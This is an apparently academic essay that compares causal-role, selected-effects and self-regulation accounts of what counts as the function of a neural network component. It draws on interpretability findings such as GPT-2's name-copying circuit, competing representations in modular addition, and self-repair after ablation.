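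Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study large networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a capacity into smaller ones, finding the parts responsible for each, and, if possible, putting the mechanism back together. Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's group found neurons that respond to curves, and used artificial images to rule out that these neurons recognise only particular curved objects. They traced the neurons' inputs back through earlier layers that detect lines. One of them then followed their description of how the neurons work to set the weights of a new network by hand, and this network responded to test images much as the original did. This is a demanding test, because if the description had left out something essential,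 the handmade network would probably have behaved differently.

Kästner and Crook also claim that knowing what a network's parts do has a practical benefit. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to anticipate in other cases.

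A strict mechanist could object that a neural network isn't a mechanism. Craver wants a complete account of the parts and activities, down to the structures that carry them out, but GPT-2 small is a mathematical object that can run on many kinds of hardware. Rabiza replies that explanations of networks can count as mechanism sketches, which deliberately omit some structural detail. A sketch still constrains the hardware, which must be able to keep the relevant states distinct. A sketch seems enough for the name circuit, because the question of why the model answers "Mary" isn't about voltages. Cummins would agree that the physical details matter less as the organisation explains more.

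Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the most exact proposal in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They think that a trained network's internal computations already form an implicit explanation of its behaviour, and that researchers should try to extract it. They call an explanation E explanatorily faithful to a model M, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate states E gives for each layer match M's activity at that layer. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which Wang and colleagues measured and which requires only that the outputs agree.

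The prompts with two Marys show why the distinction is useful. The circuit's output is close to the model's on the original prompts but differs on the changed ones, because an S-inhibition head attends to different words in the circuit than in the model. Someone who compared only outputs on the original prompts would have missed this difference. The definition is hard to apply to explanations in words, though. "Cross out the repeated name" doesn't specify a vector at layer 8, so somebody has to translate it into one, and different translations could lead to different conclusions.

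Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish causal explanations from "telic" ones, which cite a purpose or function, such as that the heart is for pumping blood. They count only causal explanations as mechanistic interpretability. But on Cummins's account a function is a causal contribution, so "this head copies names" can count as causal as long as nobody adds that copying names is the head's purpose.

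### Whether causal roles are too cheap

Almost anything a part does contributes to something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paul Griffiths's example of a piece of dirt that gets stuck in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. On Cummins's account, the dirt seems to have a function. Ruth Millikan similarly complains that the heart's thumping would become a function as soon as someone analysed the body's capacity to make noise.

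Attention heads are an even sillier case. Every head adds a vector to the residual stream and so affects the length of the final vector. If we were explaining the model's capacity to produce a final vector of a certain length, each head would have the function of making that vector longer or shorter.

Cummins accepts that functions are relative to a capacity, and uses his three conditions to identify the worthwhile analyses. The vector example meets them poorly because it explains a length by contributions to length, just as the noise example explains a sound by smaller sounds. Blocking a pipe is hardly simpler than controlling its flow, or different in kind. The name circuit meets the conditions much better, because no single head can identify who receives the drink, but each can do something simpler, such as matching a repeated word or copying one, and the answer depends on how the heads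 are connected.

Paul Davies proposes a firmer restriction, under which an effect counts as a function only if it contributes to a higher-level capacity of a system organised in levels. A beating heart makes the breastbone vibrate, but the vibration contributes to no such capacity, so it would not count as a function.

These replies exclude the silly cases, but researchers still choose which capacity to analyse, and the choice affects which functions they find. The negative name movers lower the score of "Mary", so they only hinder the capacity to answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads stop the model from being too confident, which would limit its losses when it is wrong. If so, they have a function relative to the capacity to make well-hedged predictions. Some of the name movers in GPT-2 medium also copy colours, so "name mover" describes only their contribution to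 one task.

The objection therefore applies to anyone who claims to have found the function of a head without specifying a capacity. But the claim that a head copies names when the model completes sentences of this kind is true or false whatever the researcher's interests are, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

### From making a difference to doing a job

Suppose ablating a head makes the model much worse at choosing "Mary". The head might copy the name, direct the attention of another head that copies it, or supply steady activity that later layers rely on. The ablation establishes that the head is causally relevant, but not which of these causal roles it has. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction between causal relevance and causal role in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

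Zebra finches illustrate the difference. If researchers suddenly silence a certain region of a finch's brain, the bird's singing is disrupted at once. If they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing upsets circuits further along, so the disruption doesn't reveal what the region itself contributes. An experimenter who only silenced the region might conclude that the bird can't sing without it.

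According to Hu and colleagues, researchers who want to establish a component's role should state what operation it performs. From that, they should predict which later quantities will change after an intervention and which will stay the same.

Parts of the work on the name circuit meet this standard. Wang and colleagues thought that the duplicate token and induction heads pass the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John", not the name itself. To test this, they changed position and name separately. Replacing the output of the duplicate token and induction heads with output from sentences where the repeated name stood in a different place reduced the right answer's lead. The reduction was at least 88% as large as the one from patching the S-inhibition heads. Using sentences with a different name in the same place had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads.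 A simple ablation couldn't have separated these two possibilities.

Merullo and colleagues ran a similar test on the heads that guide the movers in the colour task. If these heads supply all the information about which object the question is about, cutting them off from the question should leave the model choosing at random among the three colours. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to the one in three expected by chance. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

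Other roles in the name circuit have weaker support. Wang and colleagues did not examine the weights of the duplicate token heads to confirm that they detect repeats, and did not work out how the induction heads produce a signal about position. They also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. The MLPs have no stated role, although the model fails without them. The circuit therefore explains the copying of names well, but the detection of repeats only partly.

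Hu and colleagues also recommend asking how far a result depends on how researchers measured it, and at what level an explanation stays stable. The circuit's excellent scores on prompts with two Marys, for example, came from the method of ablation. On stability, Hu and colleagues cite evidence, including the work of Merullo and colleagues, that a circuit's general procedure can persist across tasks and model sizes while the components that carry it out change. An explanation may therefore be wrong about which heads are involved in other models but still be right about how those models copy.

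### Operation, presence and failure

The causal role account answers the operation question, and answers it well where researchers have tested the parts' roles as well as their relevance. In the original sentence, the model predicts "Mary" because some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name. Anyone can check these steps by intervening on them, and they don't follow from the fact that the model gets the answer right.

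The causal-role account is much less helpful on the question of failure. Karen Neander objects that biologists call a malformed heart a heart even when it can't pump, and say that it is failing to do its job. On Cummins's account, a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping, so it has no job to fail at. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cummins accepts this consequence, and Davies goes further by denying that natural traits can malfunction. Ron Amundson and George Lauder reply to Neander that anatomists can recognise a malformed heart by its structure and ancestry, without mentioning its function. That may explain why we still call it a heart, but not why we think something has gone wrong with it.

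The same difficulty arises for a head. If further training left a name mover unable to copy anything, it would simply have lost its role. We also can't tell from the circuit which of the model's answers are mistakes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task to study the model's errors and reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of the prompts right, but the researchers decided beforehand that the indirect object was the right answer. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave that name an average probability of only 49%. Much of the rest may well have gone to continuations such as "a friend" or "the", which are also good English. To call them errors, we need a standard from outside the circuit, such as what people use the model for.

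The account also leaves open why a part is there, as Cummins intended. Merullo and colleagues found much the same circuit in a second model, so its appearance in GPT-2 small was probably no accident, but this doesn't explain what led training to produce it. Peter Godfrey-Smith wouldn't count this against the account, since he thinks biologists use two notions of function for two purposes. Physiologists want to know how a part contributes to what an animal can do now, while evolutionary biologists ask what earlier versions of the part did that explains why it is there. The evolutionary biologists' question can be asked about a name mover too, because although it has no ancestors, it has an earlier version for every step of training.

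## The case for selection: a part's function is what training kept it for

Suppose that early in GPT-2 small's training, one attention head happened to copy a little of whatever it attended to. This made the model slightly better at predicting names, so training strengthened the head until it became a name mover. According to the selected-effects account, copying is the head's function because its early copying is why training strengthened it.

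### How an effect can explain its cause

Larry Wright developed an early version of the account in *Functions* (1973). He held that Z is the function of X if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. For example, honeybees have stingers because stingers protect the colony. This can sound as if the effect came before its cause. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, credits the biologist Francisco Ayala with resolving the puzzle in 1970. Earlier stingers protected their colonies, so natural selection favoured bees that had stingers, and today's bees inherited the trait.

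Wright's definition doesn't mention selection, and Christopher Boorse showed that it counts too many effects as functions. He imagined a laboratory hose leaking poisonous gas that knocks out any scientist who comes to mend it, so the leak continues. Knocking out scientists explains why the leak persists, but nobody would call it the leak's function. In the early 1980s, Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan independently added the condition that the effect must explain the item's presence through a process of selection. The leak fails this condition because it was never selected over an alternative.

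Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, lists three requirements for a theory of function and thinks the selected effects theory meets all of them. A theory should distinguish a trait's function, such as a nose helping its owner breathe, from a lucky accident, such as the nose holding up glasses. It should allow a function to explain why a trait exists, as when biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. And it should allow a trait to have a function that it can't perform, as a broken arm does.

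The last two correspond to the presence and failure questions, which causal roles leave open. Suppose a company rounds off a model's weights to save memory, and a name mover head can no longer copy anything. On Cummins's account, the head has lost its role. On the selected-effects account, its function is still copying, because the rounding didn't change its history, and it is now failing to perform that function. If further training had removed the copying because the model did better without it, we might instead say that the head had lost its function.

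Training history also determines whether the date neuron's response to "3/4 cup of flour" is a mistake. The response is a mistake if training strengthened the neuron because it helped predict years after dates, but not if training strengthened it because it helped handle any small number in a fixed format. On this account there is a fact about which history is true, though someone who has only the finished network may be unable to tell.

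### Selection without copying

In the traditional version of the selection account, a trait, such as a heart, gets its function from what earlier members of its lineage did to help their bearers reproduce. Attention heads have no such lineage, so a name mover head would have no function of this kind.

Garson thinks the requirement of reproduction is arbitrary. In his generalised version, a trait's function is whatever it did that led it to be copied more than its rivals in a population or to last longer than they did, which he calls differential retention. He argues that anyone who accepts the traditional version because it makes sense of accidents, presence and failure should also accept his, because it explains the same things with one fewer assumption.

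The main example is the selection of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If an experimenter covers one of a kitten's eyes from birth, most cells in part of its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye, and they still do after the cover comes off. A kitten with both eyes covered keeps cells that respond to both, so disuse alone can't explain the change. Active synapses seem to displace inactive ones. A surviving synapse acquires the function of carrying visual information because it did this and its rival did not.

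Garson doesn't extend this to every change in the brain. Under Hebb's rule, two cells that are often active together become more strongly connected, whether or not any other connection weakens. Garson thinks that such strengthening can at most amplify existing functions, because it involves no competition between connections.

Millikan can assign functions to new synapses while still requiring that functional parts be copied. Natural selection gave the brain a general ability to adapt its connections, and new connections can derive their functions from that ability. Garson finds this needlessly roundabout. If the same account were applied to a neural network, an attention head's function would derive from the purpose of the training procedure. Engineers chose that purpose, so training would no longer supply functions independently of design.

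The generalised version has to avoid giving functions to rocks. Waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach faster than the hard ones, so hardness helps a rock last, but it isn't for anything. Garson replies that the rocks are not a population, because how long one lasts makes no difference to how long the others last. Neander then suggested a pile in which the hard rocks grind down the soft ones. Garson answers, following John Matthewson, that in a proper population each member affects many others and not just its neighbours. This still seems too weak, since all the rocks in a tumbler can knock against one another. A better condition might be that the members draw on a common resource, so that what one uses affects what is left for the rest. Rocks in a tumbler don't meet this condition, because they damage each other without using up anything the others need.

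### One step of training

Language models learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program runs the model on some text and calculates the loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions were. It works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases, and η is the step size, a small number.

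A model with only two parts is enough to compare this with selection. Let its output be

y = c₁u₁² + c₂u₂²

where u₁ and u₂ are the strengths of the parts, which training can change, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed numbers that say how much each part contributes at a given strength. The strengths are squared because a signal usually passes through one weight on its way into a part and another on its way out, and here the two are equal. The target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − y)². If r stands for the remaining error, 1 − y, the update for either part is

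new u = old u × (1 + 2ηrc)

Suppose c₁ = 1, c₂ = 0.5, both strengths start at 0.2, and η = 0.1. The output is then 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, which leaves an error of 0.94. Part 1 grows by 2 × 0.1 × 0.94 × 1 = 18.8%, and part 2 grows by half as much, 9.4%.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength at the start | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Strength after one step | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| Strength at the end of training | 0.949 | 0.447 |
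| Share of the output at the start | 67% | 33% |
| Share of the output at the end | 90% | 10% |

The more useful part grows faster even though nothing copies it. The parts also affect each other, because both grow in proportion to the same remaining error. As part 1 reduces the error, it leaves less for part 2 to reduce. On its own, part 2 would have kept growing until its strength reached about 1.41.

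Still, both parts end up stronger than they began, and neither eliminates the other. That can change with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each strength shrinks by 1% per step, part 1 stops growing when the error has fallen to 0.05, because its 1% growth then only offsets the shrinkage. At that error, part 2 grows by just 0.5% per step before shrinkage, so it loses about half its strength every 140 steps and eventually contributes almost nothing. Without part 1, it would have survived and produced an output of 0.9, so it disappears because of competition, like the kitten's inactive synapses.

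### Whether this is selection

Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, would probably say that training isn't selection. For Kingsbury, selection requires repeated cycles of copying and variation, in which differences between the items affect how successfully they are copied. A process that only keeps some items and removes others is sorting, as when waves separate pebbles by size on a beach.

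Kingsbury gives three conditions that any copy must meet: it shares properties with the original, the original causes it to exist, and it would lack some of those properties if the original had lacked them. An attention head at step 1,001 of training meets all three with respect to the same head at step 1,000. But Kingsbury doesn't think the conditions are sufficient, since this week's food can meet them without being a copy of last week's food, which gave someone the energy to find it. There is also only one head both before and after the update. Kingsbury raises a similar difficulty about a gardener who tries out ideas for growing tomatoes, because the idea that finally works has survived every test without reproducing.

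Kingsbury also argues that much human learning doesn't look like selection at all. Someone can learn that Paris is the capital of France by reading it once, without having considered any other city. Gradient descent on the same sentence is a partial exception, because raising the probability of "France" after "Paris is the capital of" lowers the probability of other words. But this competition is between possible outputs, and the update may strengthen a dozen components that all favour "France" without any of them displacing another.

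Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, accepts that much learning isn't selection but argues that one important kind is. When a pigeon gets food for pecking a button, it pecks more and does other things less. Artiga counts this as selection because the pigeon's behaviour varies, gets repeated, and succeeds or fails depending on the surroundings. Garson agrees that such learning creates functions, but describes it as the retention of one disposition over another, which avoids having to decide whether one peck is a copy of an earlier one.

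Much of this disagreement is about what "selection" should mean. For the presence question, whether a part is there because of its past effects seems to matter more than whether it had offspring. Garson's version captures this in the weight decay example, where part 1 is there because it reduced the error more than its rival did. But it doesn't give a function to every component that training strengthens. If two components never compete for anything, their growth resembles strengthening under Hebb's rule.

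Evolution also differs from gradient descent in where its changes come from. *llms as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* points out that mutations are random and selection then acts over whole lifetimes, whereas gradient descent makes each update in the direction that improves performance on the training examples. Gradient descent therefore can't find by chance a change that helps little on any one example but would be extremely valuable across many situations. This may affect which components appear, but training could still keep a component because of its past effects, since the random initial weights already supply variation.

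A more serious problem is that gradient descent can strengthen a part for an effect it hasn't yet had. In the two-part example, a part with a strength of zero never grows, because its growth is proportional to its present strength. But if the output were c₁u₁ + c₂u₂, each part would grow by ηrc even from zero, so a part could first grow because of a contribution it had yet to make. Real networks contain both cases, since the weights leading out of a neuron can start at zero while the weights leading into it do not. A claim about selected effects therefore needs evidence that the part was already having the effect when training strengthened it.

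### Rival circles in modular addition

Ding, Guo and colleagues, in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied a real case of competition. They trained small networks on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face: with seven numbers, 5 + 4 gives 2, because counting starts again at 0 after 6. Networks often learn to do this by arranging the numbers in a circle. In a circle of frequency k, the number t is at the point

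(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p))

where p is how many numbers there are. With k = 1 the numbers go round in order, and with k = 2 each number is two places further round than the last. There are (p − 1)/2 different circles, and traces of all of them are present in the random starting weights.

Ding and colleagues tracked the strength of each circle during training. A few grew quickly while the rest faded to almost nothing. Circles that started out stronger, or grew faster in the first few steps, were more likely to survive, though neither fully determined which ones did. More circles survived when the network used a longer vector for each number. Linear differential equations, inspired by those ecologists use for competing species, described the growth and decline well. Some pairs of circles suppressed each other, and others grew together.

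The circles are much closer to being a population in Garson's sense than rocks on a beach are. They share limited space in the network, and the success of one affects the others' chances of surviving. We can therefore reasonably say that the surviving circles are there because they helped the network to add.

The circles' usefulness for addition can explain why the network has circles instead of noise, but it may not explain why it has a circle of frequency 5 instead of frequency 9. When p is a prime number, relabelling the numbers can turn a circle of one frequency into a circle of any other while leaving the additions correct. Each circle is then equally suited to the task, and differences in the starting weights determine which ones survive training. This is a narrower form of Hempel's problem of functional equivalents. A selection history can explain why a network has one part rather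 than another only if the other did the job less well.

### What the units of selection are

In November 2026 researchers were discussing the broader idea that circuits compete during training, which they called "circuit Darwinism". The main difficulty with this idea is identifying the units of selection. In the study of modular addition, the researchers knew which patterns to look for, but in a language model there are several candidates, and each has problems.

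Gradient descent updates individual weights, but a single weight doesn't copy names or detect dates. Attention heads do such things, but GPT-2 small has the same 144 heads at the end of training as at the start. No head is eliminated in favour of another, so training must keep or discard things that heads do, not the heads themselves. Circuits are closer to what people have in mind when they talk about competition, but circuits share parts. Merullo and colleagues found that most of the heads important for naming people were also important for naming colours. If training strengthens a shared head, both circuits benefit, and it is hard to say which of them was successful.

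Even in the two-part example, whether there is selection depends on how we divide the model. If we count u₁ and u₂ as separate parts, the growth of one limits the growth of the other. The same calculation involves no competition, and so nothing to select, if we count them as a single component that produces y.

Biologists also argue about whether selection acts on genes, organisms or groups, but they can count organisms without settling that argument first. For networks, researchers could prefer units whose growth they can predict from the units' own strengths and a few interactions between them. The circles in modular addition meet this standard. Experiments would have to show whether the components of a large language model do too, and a good answer would make claims such as "training kept this circuit because it copied names" much easier to test.

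### What training selects for

A component usually has several effects, and we need to know which of them training kept it for. Philosophers have argued about this mainly in connection with meaning. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an internal state is about something in the world only if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes. It must also have the function of carrying that information, which means that selection, which can include learning or training, favoured the state because it did so.

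They think fine-tuning provides the clearest case. After a chatbot learns to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding helpful, harmless and accurate answers. States that help the model answer accurately persist because they carry information about how things are. More tentatively, they argue that learning to predict text can be enough in some restricted areas. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because this improves its predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), also hold that language model training satisfies the selection requirement.

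*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, gives a different account of what training selects for. It argues that features learned by predicting text represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of answers, rather than the world itself.

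Training can favour a component that matches what people write or believe, even when they are wrong. Suppose thousands of web pages repeat the wrong date for a treaty. A component that helps the model predict the wrong date lowers the loss on those pages, and a component that favours the true date raises it. Similarly, if the people who rate answers believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, fine-tuning rewards a model for agreeing with them. In both cases the component's function seems to concern what people write or believe rather than what is true. The case for this reading is weaker when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If developers reward a model only when the program it writes runs correctly, the model gets no reward for agreeing with a mistaken programmer.

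Different stages of training can also give one component conflicting functions. Garson allows this for brains, where addiction may involve structures that neural selection favoured but that are dysfunctional by the standard of natural selection. Training on text prediction might have strengthened an attention head because it helped the model continue insults, and fine-tuning might then have kept the head because it helps the model recognise insults it should not repeat. In that case, what training kept the head for depends on which stage we mean.

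A related difficulty is that an animal can learn the wrong thing. Artiga, following an argument by Carolyn Price, describes two mice. Frederick becomes ill after eating a poisonous plant and learns to avoid it. Natasha becomes ill after eating blackberries, but only because acid rain fell on them that morning, and she learns to avoid them even though they are her most nutritious food. The learning worked the same way in both mice, yet Natasha seems to have learned something she shouldn't have. Price concludes that the standard for what a mouse should learn comes from natural selection, which gave mice the ability to learn.

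A language model trained on text from one period might similarly acquire a component that predicts "2019" after "Copyright ©". When it does this in 2026, it is doing what training kept it for, although most people would call the result an error. Networks have no evolutionary past against which to judge what they learned. We can use the selected-effects account to identify when a component departs from its training, but not when the training was wrong. For that we need another standard, such as what people use the model for.

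### History and present operation

Suppose we knew the whole history of a name mover, including every update that strengthened it and the text responsible for each. We could explain why the model contains a head that copies names, but we might still not know how the head copies them. In *The Phylogeny Fallacy*, Lickliter and Berry (1990) similarly warned developmental psychologists against using a trait's evolutionary history to explain how it develops in an individual. That history may explain why a species has the trait, but the trait's development depends on causes acting during the individual's life.

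The explanation "This head copies names because copying names lowered the loss" can cause the same confusion. It is a reasonable answer to the presence question, but as an answer to the operation question it omits the head's query and key vectors and the S-inhibition heads that turn its attention away from "John".

One of Olah's colleagues made curve detectors by hand. Their history differs from that of the trained originals, so any function they have must have a different basis, but the same account of how they combine lines into curves would explain both. What gives a part its function is therefore a separate question from how the part works.

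A component's history can still help researchers decide what to test. Garson thinks that knowing why a brain structure came into being can help researchers predict what it does now. If a head grew stronger just as a model began to continue repeated text, researchers would have good reason to test whether the head copies. The test might fail, because a component can remain in the network after later training has stopped it from doing what it used to do. Such a component is vestigial, and its history no longer matches its effects.

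### Explaining why without selecting parts

Some "why" questions about networks can also be answered without showing that any part won a competition. *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Ask 'Why' Questions of Minds and Brains* (Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs, 2023) proposes explaining a feature of a system by showing that it results from optimising the system for some task. For example, people are unusually bad at recognising upside-down faces. Networks trained to identify faces have a similar difficulty, while networks trained only to classify objects don't show it in the same way. This suggests that people have the difficulty because their visual systems are optimised for recognising upright faces. The explanation doesn't require the network and the brain to have reached the result by similar histories.

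Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, in *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience*, suggest why such explanations might work. The harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it well, so different systems that succeed at a hard task should tend to resemble each other. This bears on Hempel's problem of functional equivalents, because if a difficult task and a fixed architecture leave only one good way to do the task, someone who knows that the system performs it well can infer a good deal about the system's parts.

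An optimisation explanation for an induction head would be that copying by matching earlier words is the best way for a transformer to continue text it hasn't seen before, and that training brought the model close to the best solution. Researchers could test both claims by comparing the loss of models that copy by different methods, or by training models on text that never repeats and checking whether induction heads still form. This explanation avoids the problem of units because it doesn't require heads or circuits to compete.

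Optimisation also doesn't explain why a particular component is there, which selection histories were supposed to do. It can explain why a model has some head that copies, but not why this head does the copying if several could have learned to do it equally well. Nor does it explain a component that makes no difference to the loss, since the best solution would be just as good without it. A component may also be present because training stopped early, or because a better arrangement was too far from the starting weights to reach. In these cases, explaining why the component is there requires referring to what happened during training.

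## The case for self-regulation: a part's function is what the system acts to maintain

When someone loses a kidney, the other one usually grows and filters more blood. Because the body responds to the loss, we can predict that something will keep removing waste. Hempel thought functional analysis could make such predictions once researchers had established a hypothesis of self-regulation, such as "the body stays near 37°C in air between 5°C and 40°C".

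Nagel described a self-regulating system as one directed towards a condition. This means that, within some range, if one factor changes in a way that would end the condition, other factors change in ways that preserve it. Running, for example, makes the body produce more heat, which on its own would make it too hot, but sweating offsets this by making the body lose more heat. A part's function is then what it contributes to preserving the condition.

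A ball in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom when pushed, although it hardly seems to have a goal. Nagel excluded such cases by requiring the factors to be independent, so that any value of one could occur with any value of the other. The ball doesn't meet this requirement because its position determines the force that pulls it back. Heat production and sweating are independent in this sense, since people who can't sweat can still produce a lot of heat.

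### Parts that keep a system going

Two later accounts put more restrictions on what the system maintains. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, want a part's present contribution to explain why the part exists, which Cummins thought impossible. In their organisational account, a trait has a function if it meets three conditions:

- it helps to maintain the system's organisation;
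- that organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait;
- the system has different parts that contribute in different ways.

The heart keeps the body alive by circulating blood, and the body in turn maintains the heart. A candle flame also sustains itself, by melting wax and drawing in air, but it has no distinct parts with distinct jobs.

In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini defend a goal-contribution account, drawing on earlier work by Corey Maley, Justin Garson and Piccinini. A function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to an organism's survival, development or reproduction, or to helping others. If a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office, saving people from bombs doesn't become a function of headaches, because headaches don't regularly do this. A mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new sugar has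 a function immediately, whereas on the selected-effects account it would have none until selection had acted on it. A trait malfunctions when it fails to perform its function at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation, so digestion that slows down while someone is running is not malfunctioning.

### Damage followed by retraining

Training looks like a good candidate for self-regulation. If someone damages a network and then resumes training, the damage raises the error that drives the updates.

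In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small language models to find names in text. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 if the model finds every name and reports no false ones. In one model, DistilBERT, F1 fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It rose to 0.915 after two more passes through the training text and to 0.928 after eight.

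The ability came back partly in earlier layers, where neurons took on much of the response to place names. These neurons had often responded to something similar before, and they kept their old responses as well. This fits Hempel's weaker conclusion, that something will meet the need. The neurons' earlier responses also give a clue about which functional equivalent will meet it.

But training lowers the error as far as it can, rather than holding performance at a fixed level as a thermostat holds temperature. In a second model, from the GPT-2 family, F1 fell from 0.434 to 0.385 and then rose to 0.507, probably because the model had not finished learning. The recovery also depends on the retraining text. If it had contained no place names, their loss would have caused no error to drive the recovery.

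The network doesn't recover by itself either. It needs a training program and text that people have labelled. Nagel can count these as parts of the system, but relying on them is a problem for the organisational account. Updates help to maintain a neuron that reduces the error, but the neuron does little to maintain the system in return, because the program will usually run for the planned number of steps whether or not the neuron helps. Developers do abandon runs that go badly, so the neuron has some influence on whether training continues, but only through their decisions. On the goal-contribution account, the relevant goals are also the developers'.

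### Damage within a single run

A model's weights are fixed once training ends, so after that it can compensate for damage only while it is processing text. Within the calculation for one token, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model can't use its final scores to correct earlier layers.

Wang and colleagues found such compensation in the circuit that picks out "Mary". When they ablated all three name mover heads, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%, because eight backup name movers took over. Before the ablation, four of these had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mainly copied "John". Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't come to depend on any one of them.

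McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that a model can compensate for damage without having been trained with dropout. They gave Chinchilla 7B, a language model trained without it, 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on another prompt. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's score. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more to the score than usual. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less.

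These were narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text as input. Components downstream compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes they overcompensated, and the model predicted the next token better without the head.

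Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the backup name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, ablating the three name movers reduced the right name's lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to that lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The more name movers they removed, the more the backups contributed. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal output, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response helps to preserve the answer.

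### Three ways to lose 0.3

Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the right token's score, with how much the score falls when they ablate the head. If a head directly adds 1.0 and ablating it lowers the score by 0.3, other changes in the model must have made up the remaining 0.7, or 70% of the head's direct effect.

At least three different mechanisms could produce these numbers. The table gives an invented example of each.

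| What happens after the ablation | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Another head takes over most of the job | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 |
| A neuron that was cancelling most of the head's effect stops doing so | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Normalisation enlarges everything else | 1.0 + 9.0 = 10.0 | 9.0 × 1.078 = 9.7 |

Another part takes over the head's function only in the first case. In the second, the later neuron had always cancelled most of what the head added, so the head's net contribution was only 0.3, and the ablation removed all of it.

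The third case arises because a model divides its final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length before it calculates the token scores. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every other contribution becomes larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they warn that the figure is imprecise.

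### Regulation or by-product

Normalisation fails Nagel's test of independence because the length of the vector fixes the number the model divides by, just as the ball's position fixes the force on it. We can reasonably call this kind of repair a by-product, but it doesn't account for all the compensation. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation constant, the backup heads kept about 80% of the extra importance they gained from the ablation.

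Some of the rest is a side effect of another function. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of "Mary". On ordinary text, this head mostly lowers the scores of words that earlier components are about to copy. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components raise the score of "love", and the head lowers it, which makes "war" more likely. Unlike the backup heads, this head contributes to self-repair because ablating the components that do the copying leaves it nothing to suppress, so it lowers the score less. McDougall and colleagues calculate that this head and a similar one account for 39% of the self-repair in the name task.

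Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general is a by-product. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They changed this signal in steps, from its normal value to the value it would have for the opposite verdict, rather than only deleting it, and measured how later units responded.

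The contributions of most later units changed linearly with the strength of the signal, whereas a spare part that switched on when the signal failed would contribute nothing new until some point and then start to rise. Lines fitted at three strengths of the signal predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights and conclude that they oppose the signal all the time, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing. In the name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same linear pattern, and all seven were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the true-or-false task.

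The straight line is good evidence against spare parts that switch on, but it doesn't rule out regulation. A steam engine's governor regulates speed even though it acts passively and all the time, closing the valve a little for every increase in speed. We still need to know which condition, if any, the counterweights help to maintain.

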